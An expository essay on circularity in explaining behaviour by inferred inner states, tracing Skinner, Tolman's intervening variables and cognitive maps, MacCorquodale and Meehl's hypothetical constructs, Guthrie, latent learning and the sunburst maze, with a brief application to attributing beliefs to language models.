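# Inferring internal representations from behaviour without circular explanation

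## When a state inferred from behaviour explains that behaviour

Psychologists often explain what an animal or a person does by an inner state. For example, they might say that a rat takes one path because it expects food at the end, or that a man crosses the road because he believes the shop is on the other side. Investigators can't see these states, so they infer them from behaviour and then use them to explain behaviour. Critics have long objected that such explanations are circular. The objection is a serious one for the work of Edward Tolman, the American psychologist who explained how rats run mazes by the expectations and map-like knowledge he thought they had learned. It has returned with artificial neural networks, because people also attribute beliefs and knowledge to them based on their output.

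Many of the states inferred from behaviour are representations, which are internal states that stand for something, such as the layout of a maze, and guide behaviour accordingly. Even in the simplest case, explaining behaviour by such a state can be circular. A hungry rat runs up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left, and an observer explains that it turned left because it expects food there. If the observer's only evidence for that expectation is the left turn, the explanation doesn't yet add anything to the report that the rat turned left.

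### The demand for observable evidence

Behaviourism, the school that wanted psychology to study only behaviour and its circumstances, began as a complaint about the evidence from introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own consciousness. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) wrote that when one laboratory failed to reproduce another's findings, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a chemist would have checked the apparatus. Psychologists also could not agree whether there were four colour sensations or a great many. Watson wanted evidence that anyone could check. He also wanted psychologists to stop using words such as "mind" and "mental state" and to work with stimuli and responses. But psychologists can accept his demand for public evidence and still infer inner states from that evidence, which is roughly what Tolman did.

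The later behaviourist B. F. Skinner makes the argument about circularity more clearly. In *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior* (1953), he takes the sentence "He drinks because he is thirsty" and describes a chain of three links: an operation on the organism, such as withholding water; an inner condition, thirst; and the drinking. He argues that the explanation is spurious if we infer the thirst from the drinking. Inferring it from the hours without water doesn't help either, because we still need to know about those hours. He concedes that independent information about the middle link would be useful, since it would allow a prediction without any knowledge of the animal's past, but he thought such information was seldom available.

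This objection applies to physical states as well as mental ones. Skinner notes that during the First World War people explained "shell shock" by damage that explosions had done to the nervous system, though they had no direct evidence of the damage. A nerve injury postulated only to explain the behaviour explains no more than a wish postulated for the same purpose.

Skinner has a separate argument that inner states are dispensable, which is easy to confuse with the circularity objection. If deprivation determines thirst and thirst determines drinking, then deprivation determines drinking, and a science can relate those two directly. This argument would apply just as well if the evidence for inner states were excellent, so it has nothing to do with circularity.

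Psychologists who wanted to keep inner states in their explanations had to say how they would measure them. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, faced this problem with the meanings that words have for people, which they admitted must be inferred. To measure anything inside "the little black box", they wrote, an investigator has to use some observable output from it as an index. For example, the proportion of left turns is an index of what the rat expects, and its running speed might be another. Osgood and colleagues wanted an index that depended as much as possible on the state and as little as possible on anything else. To count an index as valid, they asked that it vary together with another, independent index of the same state.

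If behaviour is the only evidence available about a closed system, relying on it cannot itself be the fault. The explanation becomes circular when an investigator infers a state from some behaviour and then uses that state to explain the same behaviour. An index of the state is independent if the investigator obtains it without using the behaviour that the state will explain. The index can still come from other behaviour.

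### Three faults under one name

People who call an explanation circular may mean that it rests on an empty definition, that it counts the same data twice, or that the data underdetermine it. Distinguishing these faults matters because each has a different remedy.

If an experimenter defines a rat's expectation as whatever state produces its left turn, the definition is empty. "The rat turned left because it expected food on the left" then means only "the rat turned left because of whatever state made it turn left". That rules out an outside cause, such as a tilted floor, but explains very little. Skinner makes the same point about hunger. "He eats" and "He is hungry" describe one set of facts, so neither can explain the other. The experimenter can detect this fault by asking whether the rat could expect food on the left and still turn right, perhaps because it has just eaten or a noise frightened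 it. If the definition forbids that, no experimental result could count against the claim, and she has to tie the state to something else, such as what the rat has previously found in that arm or what it will do in other circumstances.

Suppose she does so and adopts Tolman's term "expectancy", which means a learned state representing that a given act in a given situation leads to a given outcome. The rat runs 20 trials and turns left on 16 of them. She assumes that the strength of the expectancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the probability of a left turn, so she sets the strength at 16/20 = 0.8. She then uses this value to predict that the rat turned left on 80% of the same 20 trials, and finds that it did.

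The prediction was bound to match. If the rat makes *k* left turns, her procedure sets the expectancy at *k*/20 and predicts 20 × *k*/20 = *k* left turns, whatever *k* is. Had the rat gone left 7 times, she would have set the expectancy at 0.35 and predicted 7. The estimate itself is fine, since every science fits quantities to data. Her only mistake is to use the same 20 trials again as confirmation.

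A more flexible model makes things worse. If the expectancy can change from trial to trial, it can be set to 1 whenever the rat went left and 0 whenever it went right. The model then fits perfectly but predicts nothing about trial 21. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues in *The self-evidencing brain* that we want a model that predicts the next data point with little error, and that a very close fit to noisy data is bad. Skinner's example of a professor shows the same problem. The professor is said to go to the wrong classroom because his mind is absent, and to repeat himself because he has an *idée fixe*. Each diagnosis is made after the event and given exactly the properties needed to explain it.

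Twenty new trials from the same starting point would be a real but modest test. An expectancy of 0.8 implies about 16 left turns, give or take two (if the trials are independent, the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 1.8), so a result of 7 would count heavily against it. But anyone could have made the same prediction from the first 20 trials without mentioning an expectancy. Carl Hempel gives a parallel example in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). A long record of a coin's past tosses may be a good basis for predicting the proportion of heads in the next thousand, but it does not explain that proportion.

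The experimenter can test the expectancy by changing where the rat starts. Suppose the rat has learned to run from the south arm of a cross-shaped maze to food in the west arm, which is on its left. She now starts it from the north arm, so that the west arm is on its right. To make a prediction, she must first specify which act the rat expects to lead to food. If that act is going to the west arm, the rat should now turn right on about 80% of trials. If it keeps turning left, the prediction has failed, and she cannot defend it by citing the original 16 left turns. The prediction also depends on further assumptions, for instance that the rat can tell from the north which arm is which, and that it is as hungry as before. Someone who defends the expectancy by blaming one of these assumptions needs separate evidence that the assumption was false.

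Underdetermination occurs when several different inner states fit all the available observations equally well. Strictly speaking, it is not circularity. The 16 left turns could reflect an expectancy about the west arm, a habit of turning left that has nothing to do with food, or a liking for the dimmer side of the room. Each hypothesis has definite content, and the experimenter may have been scrupulous about which data she used to fit it. More trials from the south arm would not help, because all three hypotheses would fit 1,600 left turns in 2,000 just as well. Starting the rat from the north arm separates the habit, which would send it left, from the expectancy, which would send it right. The expectancy and the liking for dim light would both still send it west, so the experimenter has to change the lamps to separate them. Experimenters spend much of their time ruling out rival hypotheses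 in this way, but it is not always possible. For some abstract machines, one can prove that no series of inputs and outputs will ever distinguish certain inner states.

### Reading a cause from its effects

Inferring a state from behaviour and then using that state to explain behaviour need not be circular. The standard example is a thermometer. Someone puts a mercury thermometer in a bath of warm water, and the column rises to 70 °C. He infers the water's temperature from the height of the column, which is an effect of that temperature. He then predicts that a lump of wax with a melting point of 60 °C will melt in the same bath. This prediction concerns a different effect of the temperature, and it could be wrong, since the wax might stay solid. If he had predicted only that the column would stand at 70 °C, he would not have tested his inference, because he had already used that reading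 to make it.

Hempel goes further and defends some explanations in which the only evidence for the cause is the effect it explains. Astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the presence of hydrogen, helium and calcium in its atmosphere, which absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be the only evidence that the elements are there. Hempel calls such an explanation "self-evidencing" and denies that this makes it circular. Everyone already grants that the lines exist, and the astronomer is not trying to prove it. If he were, the argument would be circular, because one of its premises depends on the lines.

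This contradicts Skinner, who held that inferences from behaviour could not justifiably explain that same behaviour. Hempel's position seems logically stronger, but it helps the rat psychologist less than the astronomer. The spectral lines strongly support the astronomer's hypothesis because an accepted body of theory, which physicists can test separately, may indicate that the lines occur *only* if the elements are present. No comparable theory links a left turn only to an expectation of food. By Hempel's standard, the explanation of the single left turn is very poorly supported, which is a serious fault even though the explanation is not circular.

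Another of Hempel's cases is closer to the rat. Strong ultraviolet radiation gives some people skin cancer. A doctor explains one patient's cancer by the radiation together with a sensitivity to it, and infers the sensitivity from the cancer. As long as the only test for the sensitivity is to irradiate people and wait, nobody can know of it in advance. But someone could conceivably find another test, which would let the doctor establish the sensitivity before any cancer appeared. Similarly, an experimenter who knows of a rat's expectancy only from its left turns could conceivably find another way to test for it before the rat turns.

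Hohwy describes a case in which this sort of reasoning does break down. A householder sees a footprint in the snow, concludes that there was a burglar, and cites the footprint when asked for evidence. This is acceptable until a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the print. The householder cannot reply that it was a burglar, because his belief in the burglar rests on the print. He needs other evidence, perhaps a forced lock. Hohwy treats the neighbour's suggestion as a doubt about the evidence, but the print is there either way, and the neighbour has only proposed a different cause for it. The case looks more like underdetermination, to which a circular argument is a tempting reply. The same reply is tempting in the maze. If a critic suggests that the rat followed the smell of the food, saying that the rat expects food on the left does not answer the critic.

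The comparison with thermometers also gives the sceptic some support, because thermometers containing different liquids can give different readings at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by Chang, gives readings for mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 °C, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would need to know the temperature already. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that modern physicists appeal to the theory of ideal gases, and that the historical puzzle is how anyone could have justified this before the theory and the measurements were secure.

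The figure of 0.8 depends on a similar hidden assumption, that the strength of an expectancy rises in proportion to the share of left turns. A rat that was certain of the food but explored elsewhere on every fifth trial would also turn left on 16 of 20 trials. The thermometers are still useful even though they disagree. Someone who has seen a soft wax melt when the water thermometer read 26 can use that thermometer to predict when the next piece will melt, without settling whether 26 is the "true" temperature.

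Circular reasoning does not always invalidate an explanation. John Norton argues in *Circularity* that a critic who finds a circularity in a system must still show that this particular form does harm before condemning the system for it. He believes that nobody can show this for the circularities in a mature science. The study of what rats expect is hardly a mature science, and in the case of the 20 trials the critic can easily show the harm, because the experimenter would have announced a successful prediction whatever the rat had done.

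The same problem arises with a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. Suppose a model asserts that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a user says that it believes this. If the assertion is the only evidence, and "believes" means no more than "tends to assert", then citing the belief restates the assertion without explaining it. An experimenter who asks for the capital 20 times, gets "Canberra" 16 times and reports a belief of strength 0.8 has summarised the answers but not yet predicted anything. At least two inner states would fit those answers. One represents Canberra's role and affects answers on other subjects, and the other is a memorised string of words that the question triggers. The experimenter could test for the first by asking in which city a foreign ambassador to Australia would normally live. The answer "Sydney" would count against the supposed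 belief, unless the model lacks the information that ambassadors usually live in capitals, which she would have to check separately.

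## Tolman's intervening variables and the charge of circularity

Fifteen years before Skinner described his chain from deprivation to thirst to drinking, Tolman proposed a way to measure the middle link. Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964) reprints an autobiography in which Tolman looks back on his 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*. In that book he had called an animal's purposes and expectations "immanent" in its behaviour. He meant, rather vaguely as he admits, that they were facts about the shape of the function connecting behaviour to its causes. He later thought of breaking the function into steps and putting a state or process between them, which he called an intervening variable.

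### The scheme of 1938

According to UTEP's *Edward Tolman*, Tolman's most systematic account is his article "The Determiners of Behavior at a Choice Point" (1938). A choice point is a place in a maze where the rat can go left or right. Tolman measured choices there with a "behaviour ratio", the share that went one way, so a rat that turns left on 16 of 20 trials has a ratio of 0.8. He listed six conditions that the experimenter controls and paired each with an intervening variable.

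| Condition the experimenter sets | Intervening variable |
|---|---|
| Feeding schedule | Demand (how much the rat wants food at all) |
| Kind of food or other goal | Appetite (how well this goal suits it) |
| Stimuli at the choice point | Differentiation (how well it tells the alleys apart) |
| Movements the maze requires | Motor skill |
| Number and outcome of earlier trials | Hypotheses (what it has learned leads where) |
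| Layout of the maze before and after the choice | Biases (leanings to one side) |

Heredity, age and past training also enter the scheme, since two rats may respond differently to the same conditions.

Without the intervening variables, the behaviour ratio would be one large function of all these conditions, which Tolman called *f*₁. He thought that working out *f*₁ directly, by testing every combination of conditions, would be a "humanly endless task". If each of the six conditions had only five settings, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations to test. So he split the function up. One set of functions leads from each condition to its own intervening variable, for instance from hours without food to demand. Another function, *f*₃, leads from all the intervening variables together to the choice:

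ratio = *f*₁(feeding schedule, food, stimuli, …) = *f*₃(demand, appetite, differentiation, …)

The experimenter can now pick a standard setting for each of the six conditions, then vary one condition at a time while keeping the other five at their standard settings. With five settings per condition, that takes 6 × 4 + 1 = 25 tests.

### Carrying a value from one maze to another

Each intervening variable gets its values from a standard experiment of this kind. For demand, the experimenter fixes the maze, the food and the number of earlier trials, and varies only the feeding schedule. Suppose the ratio is 0.6 after 6 hours without food, 0.7 after 12 and 0.8 after 24. She can use these figures as her scale of demand, so a rat that has gone 24 hours without food has a demand of 0.8. She assumes that this value still holds when she puts the rat in a different maze.

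This is an operational definition, which gives a term its meaning through a procedure for measuring it. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes the version that psychology students learn, in which an investigator who cannot directly measure anger measures loudness of voice instead and defines anger as that loudness. Such a definition invites the fault that Skinner complained of, because if anger is loudness of voice, a man's anger cannot explain his shouting. Tolman's proposal avoids this fault as long as the experimenter defines demand in one maze and uses it to explain choices in another.

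Results from the new maze can prove her wrong even if she doesn't know the form of *f*₃. Suppose that rats kept on half rations for two weeks also score 0.8 in the standard experiment. By her definition, they have the same demand as the rats that missed a day's food. If the two groups are otherwise alike, *f*₃ has the same inputs for both, so they should behave alike in any other maze. If one group then goes left on 90% of trials in a new maze and the other on 50%, no single quantity called demand can represent the effects of both feeding schedules.

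The proposal answers two of the complaints about circularity. The definition isn't empty, because it has consequences outside the experiment that supplied it, and the experimenter doesn't count the same trials twice. The proposal doesn't answer Skinner's other argument, that a science could relate the feeding schedule directly to the choice and leave demand out. That is possible in principle, but using demand saves work. Someone with 10 feeding schedules and 50 mazes has 500 combinations to test. If demand is a single quantity, she can measure each schedule once in the standard maze (10 tests) and then run each of the 50 mazes at, say, three levels of demand (150 tests), for a total of 160.

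In *On a Distinction between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) were unpersuaded by Tolman's appeal to an endless task. They correctly pointed out that one must establish that *f*₃ holds before using it, which means testing a fair number of the combinations that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose that in the standard maze extra hunger raises the ratio by 0.2 and better food raises it by 0.1. Together they might raise it by 0.3, or by much less if a very hungry rat will run for any food. The 25 tests that vary one condition at a time cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

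The scheme also works better for demand than for expectations. Before a rat does anything, the experimenter knows how long it has gone without food, and can be fairly sure that going without food makes it want food. The variable closest to an expectancy is the one Tolman called "hypotheses", and its matching condition is the record of earlier trials. But the dispute is about whether those trials taught the rat an expectancy or only a habit of turning left. A value of 0.8 from the standard experiment measures the strength of whatever the rat learned, and fits either account.

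### Guthrie's rat

Psychologists of the period explicitly made the charge of circularity, but a well-documented case concerns a theory Tolman opposed, the law of effect, which held that satisfying rewards strengthen habits. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, quotes the objection that nobody has an independent measure of how strong a reward is. One can define its strength only by how much learning results, which is "of course, a circular definition" if the strength is then supposed to determine the learning. The same passage offers a partial solution. Food that works as a reward in one situation will also work in others, and with other animals. This is close to Tolman's remedy of measuring a quantity in one situation and using it in another.

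Edwin Guthrie, who explained learning by simple associations between stimuli and movements, had a different objection to Tolman. Their exchange began with rats that learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. An untrained hungry rat will eat from the pan, pull back if someone draws the pan away, and seize a string that jiggles, but it will not pull in a pan that is out of reach. The trainer lets it eat and slowly draws the pan away, a little further each time, until the rat pulls the pan in from 50 centimetres. Tolman had argued that conditioning could not explain this because, as he understood it, conditioning should make the rat respond to the string with something like eating, its original response to the food. In *Tolman on Associative Learning* (1937), Guthrie replied that the trainer had enticed the rat to pull while the string was in view, that the rat afterwards pulled when the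 string was in view, and that nothing more needed explaining.

Tolman said that the rat had acquired an expectation about the string. Guthrie pointed out that an expectation alone did not predict any movement. To predict one, Tolman had to add the principle that an animal with an expectation tends to act in ways that bring it to the expected object or take it away from it. An associative account could predict that the rat would pull the string "directly without recourse to this intervening variable". The same complaint appears in a remark usually credited to Guthrie, that Tolman left the rat buried in thought.

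Guthrie's objection is almost the reverse of a charge of circularity. He thought the connection between Tolman's states and behaviour was too loose, whereas in an empty definition it is too tight. If an expectation implies no particular movement, it cannot be just another name for a movement. But fixing either fault can easily introduce the other. Once Tolman adds the principle that rats act on their expectations, he can infer an expectation from any action. Unless he has some other way to find out what the rat expects, he is back to saying "it pulled because it expected food, as we can tell from its pulling".

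Guthrie agreed with Tolman that things become signs of other things, and he accepted the word "expectation" as long as it didn't imply that the rat had language. But he found no room for stupidity in Tolman's account. Guthrie had often caught himself responding to signals quite inappropriately, and he thought Tolman's list of the kinds of learning seemed to fit only "very nice and very wise people".

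In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), Tolman conceded a good deal, accepting that conditioning can start from several stimuli at once and that animals learn a lot of stupid things. He explained that an expectation was just a "set" for a certain sequence of objects and needed neither words nor consciousness. But he insisted that the expectation came before the response. Watching the rats, he felt that they already had it on the first successful pull and pulled because of it.

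Tolman's case is most open to the charge of circularity here. His evidence that the expectation came before the first pull was the pull itself and an impression he called "pretty awful anthropomorphism". Guthrie's account explains the same pull without the expectation. Tolman had a better argument elsewhere in the reply, where he mentioned latent learning. In latent learning, animals learn a maze while hardly choosing the correct path more often than the wrong ones. If this happens, learning cannot consist in making the correct response more often, and it must exist before the behaviour that later reveals it. Tolman suspected that Guthrie didn't believe those experiments.

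### Two definitions of expecting food

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted that most statements of expectancy theory had "turned out to sound little different" from those of its stimulus-response rivals. They blamed a definition they thought was implicit in nearly all earlier versions of the theory. Under that definition, to say that a rat expects food at a certain place means that if it is hungry, has been trained on a certain path and is on that path again, it will run down it.

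Anyone who believed in stimulus-response habits could accept this definition and say "response tendency" instead of "expectation", so the disagreement was only about words. The definition also means that the rat's expectation can't explain its run, for the same reason as with the left turn in the T-shaped maze.

Tolman and colleagues therefore replaced the earlier definition with a new one, under which a rat expects food at a place if it is hungry, has trained on a path to that place, now finds the path blocked, and takes whichever other path points directly at the food. A habit of running the old path would not produce this behaviour, so the new definition finally separated the two theories. They added that no definition is true or false, and that only an experiment could show whether any rats met this one. In their experiment, 19 of the 53 rats that made a choice took the direct path.

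The new definition doesn't remove the circularity. If expecting food at a place just means taking the direct path when the old one is blocked, then "it took the direct path because it expected food there" is still no explanation. Tolman and colleagues came close to this mistake when they suggested that the other 34 rats had failed to take the short cut because they had not yet learned where the food was. By their own definition, this is little more than repeating that those rats didn't take the short cut. The suggestion avoids circularity because they also predicted that a few more days of training would get the remaining rats to take the short cut.

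A second difficulty is that the definition applies only to a rat that is hungry and facing a blocked path. It leaves open whether a well-fed rat asleep in its cage expects food anywhere. Yet in the same article Tolman and colleagues discuss a person who reads and believes a sign saying that there is bread in the kitchen. If he isn't hungry he does nothing, but they insist that he still expects bread there. They are surely right, but this means they wanted "expectation" to name something that persists even when their definition doesn't apply.

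### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

MacCorquodale and Meehl explained most clearly the choice such a theorist faces, using two examples from electricity. When an engineer says that a wire has a resistance of 5 ohms, she means that 10 volts across it will drive a current of 2 amperes, 20 volts a current of 4, and so on. A physicist who talks about electrons, by contrast, thinks that they exist, and his statements about them mean more than any list of meter readings. They proposed keeping Tolman's phrase "intervening variable" for concepts like resistance and using "hypothetical construct" for concepts like the electron.

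They looked for a test to distinguish intervening variables from hypothetical constructs, and began with vocabulary. Every word in a statement about an intervening variable can be defined in terms of what the experimenter observes, whereas a statement about a hypothetical construct contains at least one word, such as "molecule", that cannot.

Their next point is about logic, and most of the argument depends on it. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas times its volume is constant. A physicist can derive this law from the hypothesis that gases consist of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics, given some simplifying assumptions about their size and elasticity. But he cannot derive the hypothesis from the law, because the law could hold for some other reason. So the truth of the law is necessary for the truth of the hypothesis but not sufficient. For a statement about an intervening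 variable, such as resistance, the truth of the law is both necessary and sufficient. If the volts and amperes are related as the engineer says, the wire has that resistance, and no further fact could show that it doesn't.

They offered a test by arithmetic too, with less confidence. One gets the value of an intervening variable just by grouping terms in an equation that already fits the data. They illustrated it with the theory of Clark Hull, Tolman's main rival, who had given this equation for the strength of a habit:

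habit strength = *M*(1 − e^(−*kw*)) · e^(−*jt*) · e^(−*ut′*) · (1 − e^(−*iN*))

Here *w* is the amount of reward, *t* the delay before it, *t′* the time between stimulus and response, and *N* the number of rewarded trials, all of which the experimenter can observe. The other letters are constants that she fits to the data. MacCorquodale and Meehl named the last bracket "cumulative reinforcement". With *i* = 0.05, it equals 0.63 after 20 rewarded trials and 0.86 after 40. They argue that asking whether cumulative reinforcement exists can only mean asking whether the equation is correct. One could group the four factors in 15 different ways and name each group, and every resulting set of intervening variables would fit the data equally well, because the overall equation would be the same.

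It follows that nobody can accept the experimental findings and reject the intervening variable. The only open question is whether the variable is convenient. This makes it very safe, but also explains why it adds so little. "The rat ran because its habit strength was high" gives us no more information than the equation did.

MacCorquodale and Meehl do allow intervening variables some content of their own when there are several ways to measure the same one. A physicist can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle. No definition guarantees that the two measurements will agree, so their agreement is a discovery. Tolman's variable "demand" is similar. The claim that rats with equal scores in the standard maze will also behave alike elsewhere could be false, and the results in the standard maze can't establish it.

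A hypothetical construct has what they call surplus meaning. It could be false even if every law that suggested it is true, so it needs evidence of its own. They thought that a theory positing something inside the animal ought to be true, or at least compatible with what is known about nervous systems from other sciences. They accepted unobservable things, but objected to theorists who slid from one kind of concept to the other without saying so. Their example is Freud's libido, which is introduced as a harmless name for a person's sexual needs and later becomes something that flows and gets dammed up, although the nervous system has no channels that could carry it.

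An expectancy can shift between intervening variable and hypothetical construct in the same way. If "an expectancy of 0.8" is an intervening variable, it summarises how often the rat goes left under certain conditions. A critic who accepts the counts then has to accept the expectancy, but it can't explain them. If the expectancy is a hypothetical construct, it is a learned state concerning the west arm that the rat had before it moved. Such a state would explain the turns, but the claim that it exists might be false even if the rat also heads west from a new starting point, since a liking for dim light could have the same effect. A theorist who wants the explanation has to accept this risk, rather than defend the expectancy as a mere summary when critics attack it and then go back to using it as a cause.

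MacCorquodale and Meehl listed Tolman's "demand" among the pure intervening variables and judged his work "almost wholly free of hypothetical constructs". In his 1952 autobiography, which Ritchie reprints, Tolman thanks them for the distinction but denies that there are two kinds of concept. He says that all theories use hypothetical constructs, and that theorists differ only in how openly they state what the constructs are like. He describes his own as parts of a "pseudo-brain model", adding that it is far more "pseudo" than "brain".

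"All theories" is too strong, because we can use a quantity like cumulative reinforcement without supposing that it exists in the rat. But Tolman was probably right about his own theory. Someone who expects a rat's demand to carry over from one maze to another presumably thinks that something in the rat stays the same. A summary of what happened in the first maze would not by itself give her a reason to expect any particular behaviour in the second.

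### Did Tolman think that rats had maps?

In 1948, the year of that distinction, Tolman published an article claiming that a rat that learns a maze acquires "something like a field map of the environment". The phrase "cognitive map" comes from this article and now usually means a learned state that relates places or other items to one another and can guide choices the animal has never practised. MacCorquodale and Meehl criticised Tolman more harshly in 1954. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, quotes their verdict that his experiments were "embarrassments" for the stimulus-response theorists, but that his arguments for maps were obscure. They suspected him of using metaphors such as the map "to bridge over some very serious axiomatic gaps".

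They presumably thought that a theory of maps should specify what the map records. A map that records only which places connect to which will not help a rat find a short cut across open ground, whereas one with distances and directions might. The theory should also explain how running the maze builds the map, and how the rat uses the map to choose a turn. Guthrie had pointed out this last gap in 1937. Readers fill it without noticing, because they know how people use maps. MacCorquodale and Meehl evidently thought the gaps could be filled properly, since the University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists a 1953 paper in which they began to formalise expectancy theory.

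Historians and philosophers still disagree about whether Tolman meant the maps literally. In *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable*, Amundson (1983) holds that Tolman was a realist about the states he inferred, and that both behaviourists and their opponents had misread the intervening variable as a way to avoid claiming that such states were real. In *Purpose and Cognition*, Carroll (2017) takes a similar view of the 1948 article, saying that Tolman's maps "referred to real, if unobserved, processes" (quoted in Delmore).

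Delmore thinks this reads later psychology back into Tolman. On his account, the map was a tool for thinking about the causes of behaviour, and sometimes literally a drawing. He reproduces a 1949 diagram, unrelated to mazes, that Tolman labelled "Cognitive Map". It shows a person whose only route to sexual activity is blocked by punishment, and whose frustration comes out as aggression against another group. Delmore also notes that Tolman scarcely mentioned maps again for the rest of his career, which would be odd if he thought he had discovered them in the rat. In an unpublished manuscript from 1948 itself, Tolman warned against assuming that his formulae referred to anything real. In 1959 he described his beliefs, expectancies and representations as "merely an aid to thinking", with only the conditions and the behaviour visible.

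The 1959 remark is hard for the realists to explain away, but other passages are hard for Delmore to explain. The 1948 article says that the field map "gets established in the rat's brain", which suggests that the map is more than a psychologist's diagram. Delmore treats this as loose imagery, and it may be, but Tolman also writes there of "intervening brain processes" and compares his account of them with his rivals'. In 1952 Tolman said outright that his theory was full of hypothetical constructs, which Delmore does not discuss.

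Ritchie, one of Tolman's co-authors in 1946, offers a reading that fits neither camp. In his notes to the autobiography, he says that Tolman's terms name dispositions, or different ways of behaving, rather than different kinds of internal event. Physiologists might later discover what goes on inside a rat with a given disposition, but the psychologist need not begin with beliefs about it. This reading agrees well with the two definitions of 1946. It agrees less well with another of Ritchie's notes, where he says that dispositions "intervene" between environmental causes and behaviour and help to shape that behaviour, since a way of behaving can hardly help to shape itself.

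Tolman probably never settled on whether a map was only an aid to thinking or something in the rat, and he cheerfully admitted that his theoretical pronouncements were loose. Whichever he meant, the two views need different evidence. If a map is only an aid to thinking, Tolman needs to show that it helps people predict choices they would otherwise have got wrong. If it is something in the rat, successful predictions are not enough, because a rat without a map might have made the same choices.

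## Testing an inferred state in a new situation

An experimenter can avoid a circular explanation by inferring a state in one situation and using it to predict behaviour in another, preferably one where a simpler account predicts different behaviour.

### Rewards that work elsewhere

Meehl used a version of this strategy in 1950 to defend the law of effect. Postman had criticized the law as circular in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (1947), because we usually find out what satisfies an animal only during a learning experiment. He wrote that a critic could reduce the law to "The animal does what it does because it does it", though he thought this was probably unfair.

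Meehl replied that the phrase "a learning experiment" is ambiguous. Nobody can know what rewards a rat without doing some experiment, but it need not be the experiment whose result the reward is supposed to explain. He imagines a Martian scientist, who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, watching a rat that learns to turn right in a T-maze. Turning right brings the rat nearer to a green wall, into a box with knots in the wood, slightly nearer to the North Pole, and to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these consequences one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. He then gives the seeds after lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling, and finds that they strengthen those responses too.

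Meehl defines a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens at least one response the animal can learn. His "Weak Law of Effect" says that every reinforcer will strengthen *all* the responses the animal can learn, which doesn't follow from the definition. The law would be false if sunflower seeds strengthened right turns but could not strengthen lever pressing in rats that readily learn to press a lever for water.

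The law needs an independent account of which responses an animal can learn. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any failure by calling the response unlearnable. Meehl counts a response as learnable if any kind of experience can strengthen it, a definition that doesn't mention reward. He also allows exceptions, which he attributes to competing responses. For example, even if cats can learn to carry things, it would probably be next to impossible to use a food reward to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box. Citing a competing response is reasonable here because anyone can see the cat eat the liver, but the explanation would become circular again if nobody could observe the competing response.

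The Weak Law gives us an independent way to tell whether something rewards a rat. But it doesn't show what the rat has learned, because the seeds might have all these effects by strengthening habits. Tolman and his rivals disagreed about something closer to what Meehl calls the Strong Law, the claim that an animal can learn *only* when a reinforcer of this general kind is present.

### Learning before the reward arrives

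Latent learning, which Tolman had cited against Guthrie, seemed to refute the Strong Law. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett published an experiment in which three groups of rats ran a six-unit maze once a day. He counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food at the end of every run, another first found it on the third day, and the last first found it on the seventh. In the two groups that weren't fed from the start, errors hardly fell until the rats found food, then fell steeply on the following days.

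This drop in errors comes so soon that it is hard to explain by food strengthening correct turns. A rat that first finds food at the end of its seventh run has already made that day's errors, so the food can first affect the eighth run, when the rat has been rewarded only once. Rats that found food from the start improved gradually, and a single reward reduced their errors much less.

Tolman and Charles Honzik obtained the same pattern in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food, one never did, and one first found it on the 11th day. On the 12th day, the third group made about as few errors as the group that had always found food.

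Meehl pointed out that even the Strong Law could be consistent with these results, because the big drop in errors does follow a reward. A follower of Hull could assume that a very weak reward had already built up weak habits during the early runs, and that such habits make learning faster once a strong reward arrives. The assumption would not be circular as long as someone tested it on other responses. Because of this alternative explanation, latent learning in these mazes doesn't establish that rats have expectancies.

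An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa is harder to explain in this way. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran to each side twice a day for a week, and after every run the experimenters moved them to a cage with other animals. They then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. Faster learning can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same training and no chance yet to learn anything new. The rats must have learned something about what was in each arm.

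### The sunburst maze

The short-cut experiment behind the 1946 definition of "expecting food" tested whether rats also learn the direction of the food. Over four nights, Tolman and colleagues trained rats to run across a round table, through a walled alley, and then left, right and right again onto a long straight path to food. Each rat ran the whole route only five times. A 5-watt lamp behind the food was the only light in the room.

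On the fifth night the experimenters blocked the alley and attached 18 straight paths to the table, ten degrees apart, like the rays of the sun. Six of these were short because the room was too small, and the results cover only the 12 long ones. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Paths 9 and 10 were the nearest to the blocked alley. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, gives percentages that correspond to these choices by the 53 rats:

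| Path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share (%) | 17 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 6 | 7.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 4 | 2 |

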